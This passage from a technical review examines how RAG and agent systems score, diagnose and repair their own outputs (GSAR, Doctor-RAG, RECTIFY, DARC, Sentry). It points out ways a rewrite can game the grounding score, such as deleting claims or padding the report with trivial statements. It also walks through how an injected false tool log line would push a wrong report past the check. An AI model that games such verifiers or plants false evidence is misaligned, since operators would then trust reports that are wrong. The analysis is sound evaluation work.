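The judge can also abstain if its input is malformed or the evidence is too thin. Kamelhar treats this as a reason to replan and prompts the coordinator to gather more evidence. By default, the system can replan twice. If the report still scores below 0.65, the system returns it flagged as degraded. Kamelhar prefers a visible warning to withholding the report, but a repair system that doesn't read the flag would treat the report as sound.

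### The paper's five-claim example

Kamelhar works through a short report about an overloaded machine:

| Claim | Class | Type | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor use on node X reached 97% at 14:02 | Grounded | Tool match | 1.00 |
| The request rate dropped at the same time | Grounded | Specific data | 0.95 |
| This probably reflects a runaway background job | Ungrounded | Inference | 0.60 |
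| A region-wide network event is also plausible | Complementary | Complementary finding | 0.85 |
| The overload was brief | Contradicted | Inference | 0.60 |

A log shows that the overload lasted until at least 14:17, which contradicts the last claim. The score is

*S* = (1.95 + 0.85) / (1.95 + 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.85) = 2.80/3.70 = 0.757

The system therefore regenerates the report. Kamelhar expects the rewrite to drop or soften the guess about the background job and the false claim about the duration, which would raise the score above 0.80.

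But the rewrite only has to remove one of them. Removing the false claim gives a score of 2.80/3.40 = 0.82. Removing the guess raises the score more, to 2.80/3.10 = 0.90, and the system then accepts a report that still contains the false claim that a long overload was brief.

The result also depends heavily on how the judge classifies the network event. The example gives no tool output for either the network event or the background job. If the judge called the network event an ungrounded inference, the score would fall to 1.95/3.45 = 0.57 and the system would replan. If it called the background job a complementary finding instead, the score would rise to 3.65/3.95 = 0.92 and the system would accept. A complementary claim is defined as a valid view that doesn't conflict with the others, but the definition doesn't specify how much evidence makes a view valid.

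The action depends on the cut-offs as well as the labels. Oracle's *GSAR Typed Grounding*, a runnable tutorial that reproduces the 0.757 score, also defines a lenient pair of cut-offs (0.70 and 0.50) and a strict pair (0.95 and 0.85). The system would accept this report with the lenient pair and replan with the strict pair.

### How the formula treats errors

Suppose a report has three grounded claims that match tool outputs, plus a fourth claim that is wrong or unsupported. With the default settings, the action depends on the fourth claim as follows:

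| Fourth claim | Score | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Ungrounded, tool type | 3/4 = 0.750 | Regenerate |
| Ungrounded inference | 3/3.6 = 0.833 | Accept |
| Contradicted, tool type | 3/3.5 = 0.857 | Accept |
| Contradicted inference | 3/3.3 = 0.909 | Accept |

A contradicted claim lowers the score less than an ungrounded claim of the same type, because ρ halves its weight. Even a report with a third of its claims contradicted can pass, since two grounded tool claims and one contradicted one score 2/2.5 = 0.80. Kamelhar limits ρ to between 0 and 1, so a contradiction can never count for more than a lack of support. The formula doesn't need this limit, because the score would still lie between 0 and 1 with ρ at 2. The report with a contradicted tool claim would then get 3/5 = 0.60.

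The first row of the table may also be rare in practice. A claim with the tool type should trace to a tool's output, so a judge might well label an invented reading as an inference. The report would then score 0.833 and pass.

Kamelhar introduces the weights so that a system can't replace tool readings with its own reasoning without lowering its score. This works only if the report has a flaw. If the judge marks every claim in a report as grounded and every one is an inference, the weights cancel:

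*S* = (0.60 + 0.60 + 0.60) / (0.60 + 0.60 + 0.60) = 1

The main text describes the drop in score as strict, but the proof in the appendix requires at least one ungrounded or contradicted claim. In that case, the weights work as Kamelhar intends. For example, three grounded tool claims and one ungrounded inference score 0.833, while three grounded inferences and one ungrounded inference score 0.75.

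For strictly regulated uses, Kamelhar suggests moving the weights for inferences and textbook knowledge towards 0, to force the system to rely on tool output. But the same weight applies to ungrounded inferences, so lowering it also reduces the penalty for them. At the default weights, a report with three grounded tool claims and five ungrounded inferences scores 3/6 = 0.50, and the system replans. If inferences have a weight of 0, the same report scores 3/3 = 1. One remedy would be to use the evidence weights only in the numerator and count each grounded, ungrounded or complementary claim as 1 in the denominator. This report would then score 3/8, and one made only of grounded inferences would score 0.60 at the default weights.

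The score doesn't reliably separate missing evidence from misread evidence either. Of the two free-trial answers that claimed two extensions, the first was written without the rule in its evidence, and the second misread the rule. If all five claims have the same evidence type, GSAR scores the first at 4/5 = 0.80 and the second at 4/4.5 = 0.89, so it accepts both. The earlier answer with two supported claims, two contradicted ones and a baseless one scores 2/4 = 0.50, so GSAR would replan, even though the four retrieved sentences contain the correct rules.

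In these cases, the judge labels one claim ungrounded and the other contradicted, and it also lists gaps in the evidence. But the decision rule uses only the score. The system uses the judge's explanation later, when it rewrites the report or revises the plan.

### The loop and its budget

The paper gives the whole procedure as an algorithm. The system investigates, writes a report and has a judge score it. While the score is below 0.80, the system makes one of two repairs and has the new version scored. If the judge abstained or the score is below 0.65, it checks the replan budget, revises the plan and runs the specialists again. Otherwise it rewrites the report.

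Only replans count towards the budget, so the algorithm as printed can regenerate a report forever if the score stays between 0.65 and 0.80. Kamelhar writes that each score allows one regeneration, but every regeneration produces a new score, so this doesn't limit the total. In the five-claim example, a failed regeneration is supposed to lead to a replan, but the algorithm replans only if the new score is below 0.65 or the judge abstains.

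A smaller problem is that the algorithm checks the abstain flag only when the score is below 0.80. A judge might abstain because the evidence is thin but still list two grounded claims. The score would then be 1, and the system would accept the report. Both problems are easy to fix, by counting regenerations and by checking the flag before the score.

The paper also describes regeneration in two incompatible ways. In the section on actions, it rewrites the text while preserving the set of claims, whereas in the worked example it drops or softens claims. The score depends only on the claims and their labels, so a rewrite that preserved every claim would get 0.757 again unless the judge labeled some of them differently. Regeneration therefore has to change the claims to be useful.

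A system can raise a report's score to 1 by deleting every explanation and leaving only the readings, but then the engineer still doesn't know what caused the incident. The judge is given only the claims in the current report, so a contradicted claim stops affecting the score once a rewrite removes it, even though Kamelhar presents the contradiction penalty as protection against a writer who silently leaves out such claims. That's the right outcome if the claim was false, but the formula treats deleting a hard but necessary part of the diagnosis the same way.

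Locus, the agent toolkit that Kamelhar used for the experiments, was internal to Oracle in April 2026. The company has since released it as open source with GSAR included, as Oracle's *locus* describes. The released code handles the loop in several ways:

- According to Oracle's *Agent*, the standard agent runs the GSAR judge once on its final answer and returns the score and the recommended action. A developer who wants the loop has to connect it separately.
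- The tutorial does run the loop, but on a report that needs no repair. Its functions for regenerating and replanning are placeholders that return their input unchanged.
- A ready-made research workflow, documented in Oracle's *DeepAgent*, does limit both repairs. It allows one regeneration and two replans by default, and its prompt for rewriting tells the model to remove or qualify ungrounded claims.

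The research workflow replaces GSAR's score and two cut-offs with an unweighted average of claim scores and a single acceptance threshold of 0.65. It regenerates after the first failure, however low the score, and replans after later ones. This is the earlier strategy of regenerating first, which works well only if the second check misses few errors.

Weaknesses in the workflow's check would make it miss some unsupported claims. The code in Oracle's documentation splits the summary into claims at every full stop, so it breaks a figure such as 97.2 percent across two claims. It also adds the research agent's concluding message to the evidence. If that message contains a guess about the cause, the judge can count it as support for the same guess in the summary.

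The documentation for Kamelhar's framework recommends a plain check like this for most tasks because it is cheaper. It reserves GSAR for cases where accepting a wrong report costs much more than another call to the judge, someone will need to audit the evidence behind each claim, or the report is likely to claim more than the evidence supports.

### Accept rates on FEVER

Kamelhar tested GSAR on FEVER, a public collection of short claims that people have labelled as supported by Wikipedia, refuted by it, or lacking enough information. For each claim, the system retrieved the five closest texts from a small store and passed them to the judge. The store contained both the test claims and the Wikipedia sentences, and the paper describes no filter to exclude the claims, so a search may have returned the claim being checked as evidence for itself.

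A single claim can't test the weights, because the score is 1 if the judge finds it grounded or complementary and 0 otherwise. So in a second version, a model wrote a three-to-five-sentence summary about each claim. For honest summaries, the average score was between 0.96 and 0.99, and removing parts of GSAR made no difference. In the third version, the prompt asked for deliberately flawed summaries, each with at least one supported claim, one plausible inference without direct support and one confident claim that went beyond the evidence.

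The table gives the decisions on 200 flawed summaries for each of four judges. The last column shows how many replans there would have been without the middle tier.

| Judge | Accept | Regenerate | Replan | Average score | Replans without middle tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 135 | 52 | 13 | 0.83 | 65 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 65 | 56 | 0.69 | 121 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49 | 71 | 80 | 0.65 | 151 |
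| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 84 | 92 | 0.60 | 176 |

With the same formula and cut-offs, GPT-5.4 accepted more than five times as many summaries as Opus. Some of the difference may come from the summaries themselves, since the paper lists the prompts and the database as shared between the runs, but not the summaries. In larger runs with 1,000 claims, GPT-5.4 accepted 63.1 percent and Opus 11.7 percent, and repeating the runs in full on another day changed these rates by at most 1.5 points. Kamelhar concludes that anyone who changes the judge should expect to adjust the upper cut-off.

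The prompt required an overreaching claim in every summary, so a strict reader would accept none of them unchanged. By that standard, GPT-5.4 as a judge wrongly accepted about two thirds of the summaries. Kamelhar notes that the stricter judges use the middle tier more often, but does not say what accept rate would be correct.

The last column shows the saving that Kamelhar claims for the three-way decision, between 52 and 84 fewer replans per 200 summaries. This always equals the number of regenerations, because the two-way rule replans wherever the three-way rule regenerates. The experiment recorded the decisions but only simulated the repairs, so it measured how often the score fell between 0.65 and 0.80, not how often a rewrite fixed the summary.

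Rewriting uses far fewer resources than replanning, so by the earlier test for a middle tier, it has to succeed only a tenth to a hundredth as often. The saving is therefore plausible, but its size depends on how many rewrites fail.

Kamelhar also tested the evidence weights by setting them all to 1, which lowered the average score of the flawed summaries by 0.04 to 0.08 for every judge. The weights had therefore raised the scores of summaries that were flawed on purpose, which is evidence against them, although Kamelhar treats it as evidence in their favour. The scores were most likely higher with the weights because many of the unsupported claims were inferences and so counted for less.

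### What the complementary class adds

With Opus 4.7 judging single claims, GSAR accepted 100 of 200. When Kamelhar merged the complementary class into the ungrounded one, the number fell to 18. A yes-or-no rule that requires at least one grounded claim and no contradicted ones accepted 35. Kamelhar calls the difference between 35 and 100 a 185 percent improvement.

Whether this is an improvement depends on which extra claims the system accepted. Opus put 44 percent of the claims that FEVER labels "not enough info" into the complementary class. The formula counts that class as support, so the system accepted many claims that FEVER's annotators judged the evidence doesn't settle. An engineer reading an incident report may want to see such a claim as a possibility, but in this test each claim appeared alone, so it had nothing to complement.

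The effect also nearly vanished in the larger run. Opus accepted 30.0 percent of 1,000 single claims, and removing the complementary class lowered this by 2.1 points, compared with 41 points in the 200-claim run. The share of "not enough info" claims that Opus called complementary fell from 44 to 2.6 percent. The paper doesn't explain the change. Its list of practical lessons puts the effect at no more than 2.1 points at both sizes, which conflicts with its results for 200 claims.

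The class mattered more for the flawed summaries, where the prompt allowed the writer to add an alternative view. Without the class, GPT-5.4 accepted 260 fewer of 1,000 summaries and Opus accepted 68 fewer. The class therefore affects decisions, but these figures don't show whether the extra acceptances were right, and every summary still contained an overreaching claim.

Kamelhar considers the effect of the contradiction penalty the result that depends least on the judge. Setting ρ to 0 raised the average score on 1,000 single claims by 0.058 for three of the four judges. Much of this increase probably comes from the rule for empty reports. If a report consists of one contradicted claim, the numerator is 0, and with ρ at 0 the denominator is 0 too. The published procedure then assigns a score of 0.5 instead of 0. If 116 of the 1,000 claims were contradicted, this rule alone would raise the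 average by 0.058. The judges would then agree mainly because they labeled a similar number of claims as contradicted.

### Comparison with HHEM and RAGAS

Kamelhar ran HHEM and RAGAS on the same 200 FEVER claims and measured how many of the refuted claims each method caught.

| Method | Refuted claims caught | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| RAGAS with GPT-5.4 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
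| GSAR with Opus 4.7, flawed summaries | 0.31 | not given |
| GSAR with GPT-5.4, flawed summaries | 0.27 | not given |
| GSAR with GPT-5.4, single claims | 0.24 | not given |
| GSAR with Opus 4.7, single claims | 0.06 | not given |

Kamelhar concedes that GSAR isn't competitive on this measure but gives several reasons why the comparison is less damaging than it looks. HHEM had FEVER in its training data. The test also counts a refuted claim as caught if HHEM or RAGAS scores it below 0.5, whereas GSAR has to put it in the contradicted class. And GSAR's purpose is to recommend an action, which neither of the other two detectors does.

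A refuted claim that GSAR labels ungrounded still scores 0 on its own, so the system would replan rather than accept it. "Ungrounded" is sometimes the right label, because the search may have missed the sentence that refutes the claim. The paper doesn't report the share of refuted claims that GSAR accepted, which would be the useful figure. GSAR and RAGAS used the same GPT-5.4 judge, so training data can't explain the gap between them, but the difference in counting might.

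The low rates matter more for the separate classes, which Kamelhar presents as GSAR's advantage. If the judge recognises only a quarter to a third of the contradictions, a system can't rely on the classes to tell a misreading from missing evidence. Opus had the highest rate in the larger runs, 37.2 percent on 1,000 single claims.

### Agreement with an independent grader

A score is useful for choosing actions only if better reports get higher scores. To check this, Kamelhar took 50 results, spread over the range of scores, from each of two runs with GPT-5.4 as the judge, and had Claude Opus 4.7 grade their faithfulness from 1 to 5. The table shows the rank correlation between grades and scores, which is 1 if both give the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed. The pragmatic grader's prompt described the viewpoint of an engineer who accepts the absence of a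 signal as evidence.

| Items and grader | Correlation | 95% interval | Agreement on accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single claims, strict | +0.53 | +0.34 to +0.70 | 100% |
| Single claims, pragmatic | +0.25 | −0.04 to +0.53 | 68% |
| Flawed summaries, strict | −0.24 | −0.49 to +0.02 | 48% |
| Flawed summaries, pragmatic | −0.25 | −0.51 to 0.00 | 50% |

The agreement on single claims is encouraging, but the grader's judgments weren't fully independent because the grader saw GSAR's own classification of each claim, along with the evidence and FEVER's label.

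On the flawed summaries, higher scores went with slightly lower grades. Kamelhar calls this a real finding and gives two explanations: First, nearly all the summaries were bad (49 of the 50 got a grade of 3 or less), so the grades varied too little to show much correlation. Second, GPT-5.4 often counted statements such as "the passages do not mention X" as grounded negative evidence, while the grader marked the whole summary down for its invented claims.

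True statements about things the evidence doesn't mention can change the system's action. A report with one grounded tool claim and one ungrounded inference scores 1/1.6 = 0.625, so the system replans. If the writer adds two such statements, each with a weight of 0.70, the score rises to 2.4/3.0 = 0.80, and the system accepts the report with the unsupported claim still in it.

Kamelhar treats this as a matter of configuring each deployment. An operator can use a stricter judge, lower the weight of negative evidence or add another check before accepting. The paper recommends fitting the weights and cut-offs to 100 to 200 human-graded reports. It also argues that the tests of GSAR's individual parts remain valid because they compare versions of GSAR under the same judge.

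Fifty summaries are too few to show that the true correlation is negative. But the upper ends of the intervals are close to 0, so a strong positive correlation is unlikely for this judge on this kind of text. Kamelhar also considers the deliberately flawed summaries the condition closest to production. A team that used GPT-5.4 with the default weights would have little reason to think a summary scoring 0.85 was more faithful than one scoring 0.70. Kamelhar acknowledges that a language model is only a stand-in for human graders and leaves a test on real incident records to future work.

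### False tool outputs and silent failures

GSAR gives its highest weight to tool outputs, so anyone who can insert a false one can raise a report's score. Suppose an attacker adds a log line showing a runaway background job to the five-claim example. The guess about the job then becomes a grounded tool match, and the score rises from 0.757 to 3.80/4.10 = 0.93. The system accepts the report, and a repair program might stop a job that had nothing to do with the incident. A faulty sensor could have the same effect.

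Kamelhar acknowledges this risk and suggests checking where tool outputs come from, but leaves such defences outside the framework. Any detector that compares claims only with the evidence has this weakness, although a high weight for tool outputs makes it somewhat worse. Even if every claim had a weight of 1, the false log line would raise the score from 0.67 to 0.89, which is still enough for the system to accept the report.

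If the system can't parse the judge's output, it uses an empty list of claims, a score of 0.5 and an abstention, which together lead to a replan. This default is safe, but a broken judge would use up the replan budget on every report.

A more dangerous failure occurred during the 1,000-claim experiments, when a change in the login state cut off access to the judge models and four runs switched to a simple rule-based judge without raising an error. Because all four used the same rules, their results looked like close agreement between different models. Kamelhar noticed the problem from a phrase in the claims and from classifications that were identical across judges, and added an automatic check for such matches. For systems in production, the paper recommends tracking how often the judge falls back to rules or default values.

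## Finding the cause of a failure and repairing from that point

GSAR's judge records which claims conflict with the evidence and which merely lack support, but GSAR uses only the score to select the next action. Other designs identify the cause of a failure and the step where it began, apply a repair designed for that cause, and keep the work done before that step.

Jiao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doctor-RAG*, built such a system for agents that search several times before answering. The record of a run consists of reasoning steps, search queries, retrieved passages and the final answer. A small language model reads the record of a failed run and outputs the cause of the failure and the step where it occurred. Jiao and colleagues trained this model to imitate a larger one, Qwen3.5-Plus.

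### Doctor-RAG's order of checks

The diagnosis model goes through the possible causes in a fixed order, and each cause has its own repair.

| Cause | Sign | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Format error | The answer is right but worded differently from the reference, such as "27 years old" for "27" | Rewrite the answer |
| Reasoning error | The answer is wrong, although the passages contain what it needs | Reason again from the last valid step, using every passage from the run |
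| Retriever error | The passages are insufficient, although the agent sent a suitable query | Rewrite each failed query in at least three ways, fetch more passages for each, and answer again |
| Search error | The passages are insufficient because the queries were wrong | Plan new searches from the last valid step |

Rewriting and reasoning again are forms of regeneration. The repairs for retriever and search errors are forms of replanning because they gather new evidence. The system therefore searches again only after ruling out errors it could fix with the existing passages.

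To tell a retriever error from a search error, the diagnosis model checks where the names in each query came from. A query is suitable if its names come from the question or earlier passages and it is relevant and specific. Jiao and colleagues call a query poisoned if the agent invented a name in it or relied on an unsupported assumption.

Every repair except rewriting cuts the run off at the faulty step and keeps the steps before it. For a search error, the model then lists the facts the question requires and marks each as supported or missing. It searches only for the missing ones, within a fixed number of turns.

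The paper is inconsistent about runs with several errors. In the main text, the earliest error determines the cause. The published algorithm classifies the cause as a retriever error if any suitable query failed, even if a poisoned query came first. In that case, the repair would keep the poisoned query and its results as valid work.

### The same wrong answer from two causes

Jiao and colleagues give an example from HotpotQA in which an agent has to say whether Pulandian District or Kaiyuan in Liaoning is further south in China. The agent found passages that place Pulandian in the south of Liaoning province and Kaiyuan in the northeast, yet it answered Kaiyuan. The table shows a simplified version of that run next to an invented one in which the agent looks up a different Kaiyuan, in Yunnan province.

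| | Misread evidence | Wrong search |
|---|---|---|
| First search | Pulandian is in the south of Liaoning | The same |
| Second search | Kaiyuan, Liaoning, is in the northeast | Kaiyuan, Yunnan, is close to Vietnam |
| Answer | Kaiyuan | Kaiyuan |
| Diagnosis | Reasoning error at the comparison | Search error at the second query |
| Work kept | Both passages | The passage on Pulandian |
| Repair | Compare the two places again | Search for Kaiyuan in Liaoning |

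As in the earlier cost example, mistaking the wrong search for a misreading is worse than the reverse, because comparing the same two passages again would probably give the same wrong answer. A faithfulness detector might even accept that answer, because the passages do support it.

### Repair rates and computing time

Jiao and colleagues compared Doctor-RAG with three alternatives on the same failed runs. A full rerun starts again from scratch. A step-wise retry checks the reasoning steps in order and continues from the ones that pass, but doesn't classify the error. RAG-Critic, which Dong and colleagues introduced in 2025, assigns the failure to a broad category, then writes and carries out a new plan, but doesn't locate the faulty step. The repair rate is the share of wrong answers that exactly match the reference after repair. The table gives averages over HotpotQA, 2Wiki and MuSiQue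 for three agent designs, all using Qwen3-8B.

| Agent design | Full rerun | Step-wise retry | RAG-Critic | Doctor-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 12.2% | 8.1% | 13.9% | 21.8% |
| Search-o1 | 9.8% | 7.3% | 9.9% | 22.5% |
| Search-R1 | 16.6% | 7.4% | 12.2% | 19.8% |

With ReAct, Doctor-RAG raised exact matches by 31.6 points on HotpotQA and 26.0 on 2Wiki, but by only 7.7 on MuSiQue, where RAG-Critic raised them by 6.9. Diagnosing a failure without locating it can also work less well than simply rerunning the agent. When the agents used Llama 3.1 8B, RAG-Critic, which gives no location, repaired fewer runs than a plain rerun for all three agent designs.

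Doctor-RAG was also the fastest. Repairing all the failed ReAct runs on the three datasets took 937 seconds, including diagnosis, compared with 2,482 seconds for full reruns, 2,936 for step-wise retries and 17,150 for RAG-Critic. These times exclude training the diagnosis model.

The next table breaks down Doctor-RAG's results by cause. A diagnosis counts as right if it agrees with Qwen3.5-Plus.

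| Cause | Failures | Diagnosis right | Repaired after a right diagnosis | Repaired after a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format | 376 | 94.9% | 41.3% | 11.1% |
| Reasoning | 420 | 70.7% | 26.5% | 15.8% |
| Retriever | 1,633 | 89.1% | 17.7% | 12.2% |
| Search | 702 | 62.0% | 16.5% | 7.2% |

About three quarters of the failures lacked evidence, and Doctor-RAG repaired only about 16 percent of those. In the earlier example, where a replan cost 10 and a wrong answer cost 50, a 16 percent chance of success would save only 8 on average, so replanning may not be worthwhile at that rate. Stronger models would probably do better than the small ones in this test.

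The repair rate for format errors overstates the practical benefit. The repair lists at least ten possible wordings, and the evaluation counts a success if any of them matches the reference. A live system has to send one answer, and a reader would accept "27 years old" without the repair. Format repairs account for roughly a quarter of Doctor-RAG's successes. Without format errors, its repair rate would be about 17 percent instead of 20.

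Correctly diagnosed failures are repaired more often, but the misdiagnosed ones may simply be harder to repair. To separate the two effects, Jiao and colleagues repaired the 587 misdiagnosed failures again using Qwen3.5-Plus's labels. The repair rate for these failures rose from 17.2 to 19.8 percent, which adds only about half a percentage point to the rate over all 3,131 failures. Most of the wrong labels confused retriever errors with search errors, and the repairs for those two overlap. Jiao and colleagues don't explain why the repair rate with the wrong labels was 17.2 percent in this test but 10.5 percent in the main results.

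### The correct answer in the diagnosis prompt

These results don't carry over directly to live use, because the diagnosis prompt contains the correct answer. The appendix shows that the diagnosis model receives this answer in both training and use, with an instruction not to question it. Jiao and colleagues also apply the method only to runs they already know have failed, and describe it as a way to repair known failures.

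A live system doesn't have the correct answer, so the model can't check for a format error by comparing the system's answer with the correct one. Judging sufficiency also becomes harder, because the model has to decide whether the passages settle the question instead of looking in them for a known answer. Doctor-RAG's repair prompts don't include the correct answer, but its choice of cause and step depends on it, so some of its lead over a full rerun may come from information that the rerun doesn't use.

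A live system also needs a detector to decide which runs to diagnose. Doctor-RAG has no category for a sound answer, so every false alarm would lead to a repair that could spoil the answer. The method is better suited to development, where a team has test questions with known answers and wants to learn which component fails most often.

In *SearchAuditor*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) withheld the correct answer but told the model that the run had failed. Three prompts analyse the run: one covers it as a whole, one works back from requirements the evidence doesn't meet, and one goes through the decisions in order. A further call compares the three reports with the original messages and picks a step and a cause.

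With GPT-5.5, the method placed the faulty step within an accepted range in 58.7 percent of 1,243 failed runs. It got the step, the cause and the repair instructions right together in 32.3 percent. On a web-search test, resuming Kimi-K2.6's failed runs with the method's instructions corrected 17.4 percent of them, raising accuracy from 34.0 to 45.1 percent. The 1,243 runs included only failures that human annotators could explain from the record, so the method might find the cause less often in ordinary use.

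A model that is good at explaining failures may be bad at preventing them. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested both abilities on agents doing simulated office work for an online shop. In one task, a model saw a whole failed run and chose one action to replace. In the other, it watched a run without knowing how it would end and could replace one irreversible action, such as a refund, before the agent carried it out.

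To score a replacement action, Canale and Soulis restored the state before that step and let the agent continue five times. They then subtracted the success rate when the agent repeated its original action, so a model got no credit for failures the agent would have fixed anyway. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best models at repairing finished runs but the weakest of five live supervisors. On the same runs, it scored 14.5 points lower when supervising live than when repairing them afterward. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small open-weight model, was one of the two best supervisors.

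Doctor-RAG fixes 21.8 percent of ReAct's failures, but a plain rerun fixes 12.2 percent, so the diagnosis and targeted repair add about 9.6 points.

### Choosing where to restart

Keeping earlier steps helps only if those steps are sound. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) estimates where coding agents' runs go wrong by continuing them many times from different steps. In one run, 9 of 32 continuations from step 5 succeeded, but none of the 32 from step 6 did, where the agent had settled on a wrong theory of the bug. Three model judges placed the failure at step 17, and another at step 49. A repair that kept the first 16 steps would also have kept the wrong theory.

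Pothuru and colleagues describe a run on which five diagnosis methods gave four different results. The agent had to name the president of the country that set up a Commission on Truth and Friendship with the country where Satyo Husodo was born. It found Indonesia, then East Timor, then the president, Francisco Guterres. The researchers replaced "East Timor" with "Chris Harrison" in the passages from the second search and let the agent continue. Its final answer was that the president's name was not available.

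Two methods identified the first search as the cause of this failure, a language-model judge chose the third search, and a simple rule chose the final answer. Only one method found the altered search, by repairing one search at a time, leaving the rest of the run unchanged, and checking whether the answer became correct. This check again requires knowing the correct answer. One of the two methods that chose the first search is labeled Doctor-RAG in the benchmark, but it is a simple word-overlap rule, not the trained diagnosis model.

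Restarting too late keeps the fault in the run. When Canale and Soulis forced a strong model to intervene at the last step, its score fell by 17.1 points. Restarting too early discards sound work, and redoing it takes time and can reduce accuracy. On MuSiQue, Doctor-RAG's average gain fell from 11.4 points to 8.6 when it repaired every run from the beginning. The tasks differ, so the two drops aren't directly comparable, but they suggest choosing the earlier step when two are equally plausible.

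### RECTIFY and the case for checking retrieval first

Murugaraj, Lamsiyah and Theobald (2026), in *RECTIFY*, present a tool that proposes repairs to a developer instead of making them itself. An evaluator first scores a batch of answers. RECTIFY then checks each failure against four groups of causes in this order:

1. Abstention: the system answered confidently when the evidence was missing, partial or ambiguous.
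2. Retrieval: the passages are incomplete or full of irrelevant material.
3. Grounding: the passages are adequate, but the answer departs from them.
4. Generation: retrieval and grounding are adequate, but the answer is incomplete or unclear.

Abstention comes first because Murugaraj and colleagues want to deal with confident, unsupported answers before anything else. Retrieval comes before grounding because a faithfulness score is hard to interpret when the passages are weak or noisy. In the free-trial example, the retriever missed the rule, but a low score for the guess about two extensions might lead a developer to write a stricter prompt instead of fixing retrieval.

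RECTIFY would probably put that guess in the abstention group, and the suggested repair would stop the guess without finding the missing rule. But RECTIFY records a second group when several conditions apply, so a developer could see that retrieval also needs work.

Within the four groups, RECTIFY distinguishes 23 problems, each with a suggested change to the system's settings. A developer approves, edits or rejects the change, and can test it by rerunning the affected questions. In a trial with 100 questions about fictional companies, adding a reranker, which puts the most relevant passages first, improved all seven cases of noisy retrieval. For questions that needed several documents, raising the number of passages from three to six improved five of eight cases and made one worse.

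The trial also shows how many false alarms this kind of routing can raise. Before the checks, RECTIFY removes answers that match a known correct answer and have support in the passages, as well as correct refusals to answer. This reduced the cases for repair from 68 to 16 with keyword search and from 54 to 5 with vector search. A live system has no answer key, so it would have sent dozens of acceptable answers for repair. Some of these false alarms may be due to the evaluator, Mistral-7B, which is an old and small model.

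### DARC's fixed policy for each family of tasks

A team can also diagnose a whole family of tasks in advance, as Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) do with a system called DARC in *Diagnosis Before Recovery*. They call a failure signal actionable if it selects a permitted repair or sets one of the repair's parameters, rather than just adding text to the prompt. A compiler error is usually actionable because it points to a particular kind of fix, whereas a bare message that the task failed is not.

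DARC first runs an agent on development tasks, and a language model identifies the most common type of failure. DARC then excludes repairs that can't address it. On a set of training tasks, it measures how often each remaining repair succeeds and how much it costs, then scores short sequences of repairs:

score = success rate − λ × (average cost above a free allowance)

Suppose one sequence of repairs solves 80 percent of the tasks within the allowance, while another solves 85 percent but takes five steps more than the allowance. With λ at 0.02, the first scores 0.80 and the second scores 0.85 − 0.10 = 0.75, so DARC chooses the first. For every task in the family, it then tries the repairs in that order until one succeeds.

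Wang and colleagues compared the repairs DARC chose with generic advice and with repairs meant for a different kind of failure. The table gives success rates or accuracy.

| Tasks | Main failure | Matched repair | Matched | Generic | Mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld: household tasks in a text simulation | Impossible actions | Offer only the 12 best-ranked valid actions | 91.9% | 52.2% | 52.2% |
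| AppWorld: tasks across several apps | Missing steps in a procedure | Supply instructions for the apps | 70.2% | 61.9% | 64.9% |
| Finance: extracting tags and formulas | Wrong output format | Show one or two examples | 94.5% | 80.5% | 37.8% |

Matched repairs did best everywhere, though the confidence intervals for AppWorld overlap. Mismatched repairs appear to have been mostly useless on the household and finance tasks. The unaided agent scored 38.0 percent on the finance tasks, almost the same as with mismatched repairs, and 40.1 percent on the household tasks, lower than with mismatched repairs. Wang and colleagues argue instead that the mismatched repairs actively conflicted with what these tasks needed.

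A correct diagnosis also helps little unless the repair changes what the agent can do. In one test on household tasks, the agent solved 39.6 percent unaided, 38.8 percent with instructions based on the diagnosis, and 43.3 percent when restricted to a short, ranked list of valid actions. With both the instructions and the restriction, it solved 88.8 percent.

In another household test, Wang and colleagues skipped the diagnosis and searched for the best sequence among all the repairs. This succeeded 98.5 percent of the time, compared with 99.3 percent with the diagnosis, a difference that was not statistically significant. For a fixed policy, then, the main benefit of the diagnosis was that it reduced the search from 400 sequences to 40.

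DARC also needs a way to tell when a repair has failed. In the tests, the benchmark's own checker triggered the next repair in the sequence. A live RAG system would have to use a detector, which could end the repairs while the answer is still wrong or trigger more when it is already sound.

### Checking that a repair fixed its target

A repair can raise an overall score without fixing the problem that triggered it. In the GSAR example about an overloaded machine, the system could accept a rewritten report that still contained the false claim about the duration. Checking for that specific failure would catch this.

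In *Sentry*, Ji, Lu and colleagues (2026) built such a check for agents that shop online, use apps and fix software. It examines the agent's current action and last five steps. If the action is invalid, Sentry requests a valid one and confirms that the environment accepts it. If the agent is looping or its reasoning doesn't fit what it has observed, Sentry adds advice based on repairs that worked for similar failures.

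After ten more steps, a language model judges whether the original problem has stopped and the agent is making progress again. The model isn't given the task's final score. If it judges that the repair worked, Sentry stores a short lesson for later failures. When Ji and colleagues stored lessons without this check, the average reward on the shopping tasks fell from 0.468 to 0.343.

To measure the effect of the advice, Ji and colleagues split runs into two copies at 200 points where Sentry would have stepped in. One copy received advice and the other continued without it. The agent recovered in 60.5 percent of the copies with advice and 33.5 percent of those without. The final score was higher with advice in 74 pairs, lower in 25 and equal in 101. Fixing the immediate problem therefore helped, but often wasn't enough to change the final score.

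Unnecessary repairs did more harm than unverified lessons. When Sentry gave advice at every scheduled check, whether or not it had found a failure, the shopping reward fell to 0.136, below the unaided agent's 0.170. Sentry used 1.54 times as many tokens as the agent alone. People agreed with its judgments of recovery in 81.8 percent of cases, so some failed repairs still pass its check.

A RAG system could apply the same idea by storing the claim that triggered a repair and checking that claim separately in the new answer. If the repair was meant to find a missing fact, the check should also confirm that the new passages contain it. Otherwise, the system could pass the check by deleting the claim.

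### Diagnosis per case or a policy per family

Diagnosing each flagged answer individually takes at least one more model call, and the model has to read the record of the whole run. These records averaged 65,100 tokens in Liang and colleagues' collection. With a fixed policy, the team does most of the work beforehand by trying every permitted repair on training tasks. Choosing a repair then takes no extra computation, but the team may have to repeat the trials when the model or the documents change.

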